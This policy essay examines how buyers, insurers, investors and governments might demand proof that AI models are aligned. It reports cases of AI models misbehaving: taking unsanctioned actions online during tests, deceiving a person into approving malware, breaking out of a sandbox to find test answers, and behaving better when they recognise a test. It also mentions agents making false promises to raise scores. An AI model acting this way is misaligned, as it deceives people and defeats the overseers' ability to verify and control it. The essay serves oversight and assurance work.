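Even customers who will not fund alignment research could refuse to buy a model until somebody proves that it behaves as intended. Insurers, investors and governments could demand the same proof before they cover, finance or permit it.

### What the proof would have to show

Alignment assurance is evidence, preferably from an outside check, that an AI system will behave as intended. Software buyers already know security certificates, which indicate that a company has controls against intruders, and accuracy tests, which measure how often a system gives the right answer. The firm that sold the bank its complaints agent could have a certificate and good test results and still supply an agent that makes false promises about refunds.

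| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificate | Fraudsters will struggle to reach customers' balances | Whether the agent misuses the access it is supposed to have |
| Accuracy test | The agent quotes the right fee in 99% of sample questions | Whether it tells the truth when a false answer would score better |
| Alignment assurance | The agent tries to settle complaints rather than raise its score, even when nobody is checking | Honest mistakes and break-ins |

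An alignment assurance is a claim about future behaviour, including in situations that the testers did not think of. It has to specify the model's version, instructions and tools, because an agent that behaves well with a £50 refund limit might not with a £5,000 one. It also has to rule out that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Somebody has to repeat the checks whenever the developer updates the model.

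The claim that a model is aligned gets harder to support as the model gains power. Testers can give a bank's agent a copy of the refund system filled with imaginary customers, but a developer cannot safely give a model real control over training its successor to find out what it would do.

### What tests, audits and interpretability can support

Tests can prove that a model misbehaves. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, according to CSIS. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that hid malware. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were also being tested. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to measure their hacking skills in a sealed environment. Like the complaints agent, the models were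 pursuing a score, and they broke out to look for the test answers.

A clean result proves much less. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and polluted less while a test was running. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model will always fail a certain test unless it recognises it. An aligned model always passes. The auditor's remaining doubt after a pass depends on how often a misaligned model would recognise the test:

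| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

At 90%, the test was hardly worth running. Repeating it would add little, because a model that recognised the test once would probably recognise it again.

Interpretability researchers try to get around this by looking inside the model. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved somewhat more often after its internal signs of recognising a test were suppressed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

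That is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but weaker evidence that they would find a goal nobody had planted, since the teams knew there was something to look for. Auditors can use interpretability to form or confirm a suspicion, but no published method lets them read a model's goals from its weights and certify them.

An auditor can also examine the company, checking whether it ran the tests it promised and whether its safety staff could delay a release. But a developer could follow its own framework exactly and still release a misaligned model if none of the framework's tests can detect the misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. The proposal's severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and procurement conditions all rely on methods that do not exist yet.

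### Corporate buyers and AIUC-1

The bank could refuse to renew its contract without proof that the agent stays within its limits. That threat would work on the software firm, which has competitors, but would have little effect on a frontier developer, whose liability terms even large companies tend to accept.

Sellers have begun to obtain certificates, which is the clearest sign that buyers are asking for proof. The best-known standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

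According to its partner Schellman, an audit firm, AIUC tests an agent in thousands of hostile scenarios derived from real incidents, repeats the tests every quarter and issues the certificate. Schellman collects the evidence and writes the report. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, says the tests check for failures including leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. It recommends certification especially to companies in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

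The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involved more than 5,000 simulations. If an agent passed all 5,000, an auditor could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.06% of similar situations. If the agent handled a million conversations a year, all similar to the tests, that rate would still allow up to 600 failures. The real number should be lower because ordinary customers are less hostile than the test scenarios, but the result doesn't show how often the agent would fail in situations unlike those tested.

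The security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A certificate for an agent that could only read accounts is little help in judging a new version that can pay refunds. Even a perfect certificate of this kind would concern only a bank's own losses, and no bank needs to know how the underlying model behaves inside the company that built it.

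### What insurers ask

Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it, and a few have begun to ask for evidence. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about how clients govern AI, and that Munich Re tested a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. These insurers are exceptions. Insurers probably ask little about risks they have not priced, and a July 2026 report by 37 co-authors from AIUC, the broker Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, and research teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unpriced silent coverage.

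Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, so underwriters cannot examine it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because releases are restricted and every leading model scores near the top on public benchmarks.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers tend to assume that AI cover will develop as cyber cover did. Cyber cover took about 20 years to mature, during which insurers removed digital losses from their general policies and sold separate cyber policies instead. Large data breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave them enough data on losses to set prices. By the late 2010s, American cyber premiums totaled several billion dollars a year.

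*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, credits cyber insurers with improving security across many companies and argues that insurers should do the same for AI. Applicants for cyber insurance fill in long questionnaires about their defences, and those with good defences pay less.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarises, think cyber insurance mostly failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS agrees that cyber insurers priced risk without verifying their clients' controls. This account is more convincing than the OECD piece, which offers no evidence that the questionnaires, whose answers can go unchecked, reduced losses.

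Competition makes verification hard to sustain. Suppose one insurer charges the bank $100,000 but requires it to spend $50,000 testing its agent, while a rival charges $130,000 and requires no test. The bank saves $20,000 by choosing the rival, even if the test would also have prevented $40,000 of harm to people who could never claim. Counting that harm and the $30,000 difference in premiums, the test was worth $70,000, which is $20,000 more than it cost.

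Insurers can share the cost of an AI audit more widely than a cyber audit, because thousands of companies use the same few models, while their computer systems differ. A $5 million audit of one model, shared among 1,000 policies, would cost $5,000 per policy. Each insurer would still have to check how its own clients use the model, and each would prefer that a competitor pay for the audit.

AI looks harder to insure in other respects. Developers replace models within months, so records from an old model may not apply to a new one. Insurers have improved safety before. For example, American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, known for its crash tests, in 1959. But fires and crashes are common enough for insurers to learn from, and an AI model, unlike a building, may behave differently when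 it is being tested.

CSIS would start with a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from punishment. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily but be legally required to report severe ones. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory, standardised reporting. For catastrophic risk, the valuable reports would be those of near misses. The Hugging Face break-in caused little lasting damage, so it might barely appear in claims records, but it showed a lot about what a model would do for a test score.

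### What investors ask

Investors can demand information before they buy shares and sue if a company misleads them. American securities law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, but not their claims about alignment. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure alignment might decline, and investors still bought every share on offer, accepting disclosure of the problem without proof that Anthropic had solved it.

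Shareholders might ask for more proof after an expensive accident. Even then, they would want protection against losses to the company. At Anthropic, the founders could also outvote them on most matters.

### What governments have begun to require

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, and the accompanying code of practice calls for outside evaluators in most cases. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. In July 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. So for now, the EU requires more of frontier developers than of a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications.

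An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS says that Illinois and New York also require outside audits, but that neither state licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or attaches legal consequences to their findings. A developer could pick a friendly reviewer and file a report that might show little more than that the paperwork exists.

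Connecticut has tried to create better auditors. From July 2027 it can license up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against outcomes set by the state. Companies can choose whether to take part, and passing a check will count as evidence in their favour in civil lawsuits.

An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would go much further by giving a company that passed an IVO's check a legal presumption against liability for the kind of harm checked. A victim could overcome it only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the IVO, or concealed a serious risk found later. This would give companies a strong reason to seek verification, but it would make a mistaken certificate worse than none. If an IVO wrongly passed the complaints agent and nobody had lied, customers with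 missing refunds would probably have a weaker case than they would without the certificate. The supplier would also have less reason to keep looking for faults.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In September, six companies signed an accord under which a committee of each company's board will review the results of its safety controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

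The accord's controls mention alignment by name. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. That would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, but it is not clear that it would cover a model that sabotaged safety research using access its developer had given it.

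The government has also shown that it can stop a release. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing them back. However, it demanded better security, not proof that the models were aligned.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would turn such demands into law. None had passed by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

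| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive power | The fewest requirements, with no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

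The FRONTIER Act grew out of a bipartisan draft from June that would have required large developers to hire an IVO within a year and again every six months. The IVO would have judged both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. Checking both is a better safeguard against mere paperwork than auditing compliance alone.

The version of the bill introduced in July, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to her office (2026). Such a threshold is easy to check, but a developer could avoid it by building equally capable models with less computation.

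Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. OpenAI had already argued publicly for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to requiring proof of alignment. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, and Anthropic expects sabotage to become possible first in internal use. The regulator could also forbid fully automated AI research by requiring a set level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The bill cannot settle whether evaluators could tell an aligned model from one that recognised their tests.

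### Who would do the checking

All of these schemes need auditors, and few exist. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that the group wants to make outside audits of frontier developers "effective and universal". AVERI does not plan to sell audits itself. Brundage told Fortune (2026) in January that accounting and testing firms, or new companies, could take up the work.

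*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with more than 30 researchers, proposes that auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information and grade the result on four levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system. The Decoder likens it to current practice, in which outsiders run a few tests with restricted access. Level 4 is continuous checking designed to withstand deception and strong enough to support an international treaty. The Volkswagen problem requires auditing near Level 4, but the industry is still near Level 1.

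Government institutes can get access that a private auditor might not, and they don't depend on fees from developers, but they answer to the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also declined to publish its framework for evaluating models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The public cannot judge whether passing a secret test means anything, and a company that fails one cannot show that politics influenced the result.

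If developers choose and pay their auditors, they may shop for lenient ones. The law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the agencies, whereas IVOs would need a licence and their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but developers would still pay their auditors, so an auditor earning $5 million a year from a developer would lose that income if it failed a model and the developer went elsewhere. A regulator could remove the temptation to be lenient by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

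AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and Zeltser cites a critic who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders answer that if they certified a client carelessly, they would have to pay the resulting claims. This is a good answer for ordinary losses, but AIUC covers at most $50 million per client, so a $50 billion disaster would cost it no more on that policy than a $50 million one.

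The groups making the case for outside checks also have ties to one another. The nonprofit Fathom devised the IVO model and paid for the CSIS paper that recommends it. Both Fathom and AIUC help fund AVERI. Their arguments may well be right, but their endorsements are not independent.

### Losses too large for private insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would then have to examine every developer. But Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to make policyholders more careful only when insurers can observe how careful they are, and insurers would consider losses only up to the policy limit. Compulsory insurance would therefore increase the demand for assurance but would not provide it.

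For larger losses, CSIS recommends a backstop based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, each nuclear operator carries private insurance, the whole industry pays into a second layer after an accident, and the government stands behind both. AIUC and its co-authors suggest about $500 million for the first layer of an AI version and a pool in the low tens of billions for the second. With a pool of $20 billion, three accidents of different sizes would divide up like this:

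| Total loss | Developer's own cover | Industry pool | Left for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $979.5 billion |

If six developers shared the pool equally, each could owe about $3.3 billion for a competitor's accident. That would give them a reason to insist on audits of one another, and they have little reason to now. In a trillion-dollar catastrophe, though, the industry would pay only about 2% of the damage, and its members might have lost too much value to pay even that.

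The government's layer creates moral hazard, because developers can take more risk if taxpayers bear the worst losses. AIUC and its co-authors criticise the federal terrorism insurance programme, set up after the attacks of September 2001, for the same reason, and say it works as a subsidy. Trout's proposal to charge developers in advance would reduce the problem, but the government would need to measure the risk each developer creates, which requires the same missing evidence about alignment.

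CSIS also admits that the nuclear comparison is loose. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator. A faulty model could cause damage through millions of business systems at once, and lawyers could argue for years over whether the losses counted as one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define the trigger in advance, and to collect loss data before committing any money.

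The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about the insurability of AI are exaggerated and expect a private market to develop by itself. CSIS replies that a public backstop would cost nothing if it were never used. There would be no payouts, but the promise of public money can change how much risk companies take long before anyone makes a claim.

### Which demands reach catastrophic risk

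Demanding proof of alignment can reduce catastrophic risk only if the party demanding it cares about losses far beyond its own and can examine a model before the developer relies on it. Corporate buyers meet neither condition. Insurers and investors can examine a company more closely, but they have no financial reason to care about harm beyond the policy limit or the value of their shares, so their demands cover only business losses, though some of those are large.

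Commercial demand still has side benefits, because it pays for testers and for records of near misses. Banks, their insurers and people who fear loss of control all worry about agents that enter systems without permission, so checks against that behaviour are the most likely to spread for commercial reasons. There is no obvious commercial buyer for checks for sabotage inside a developer.

That leaves governments, which can stop a release and have a duty to people who own no shares or insurance policies. So far they have used this power mainly for security. The SAFE AI Act covers more of the places where a misaligned model could do the most damage than any other measure on offer. Most of its provisions would start 18 months after it became law, which is half the three-year period in which Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover.
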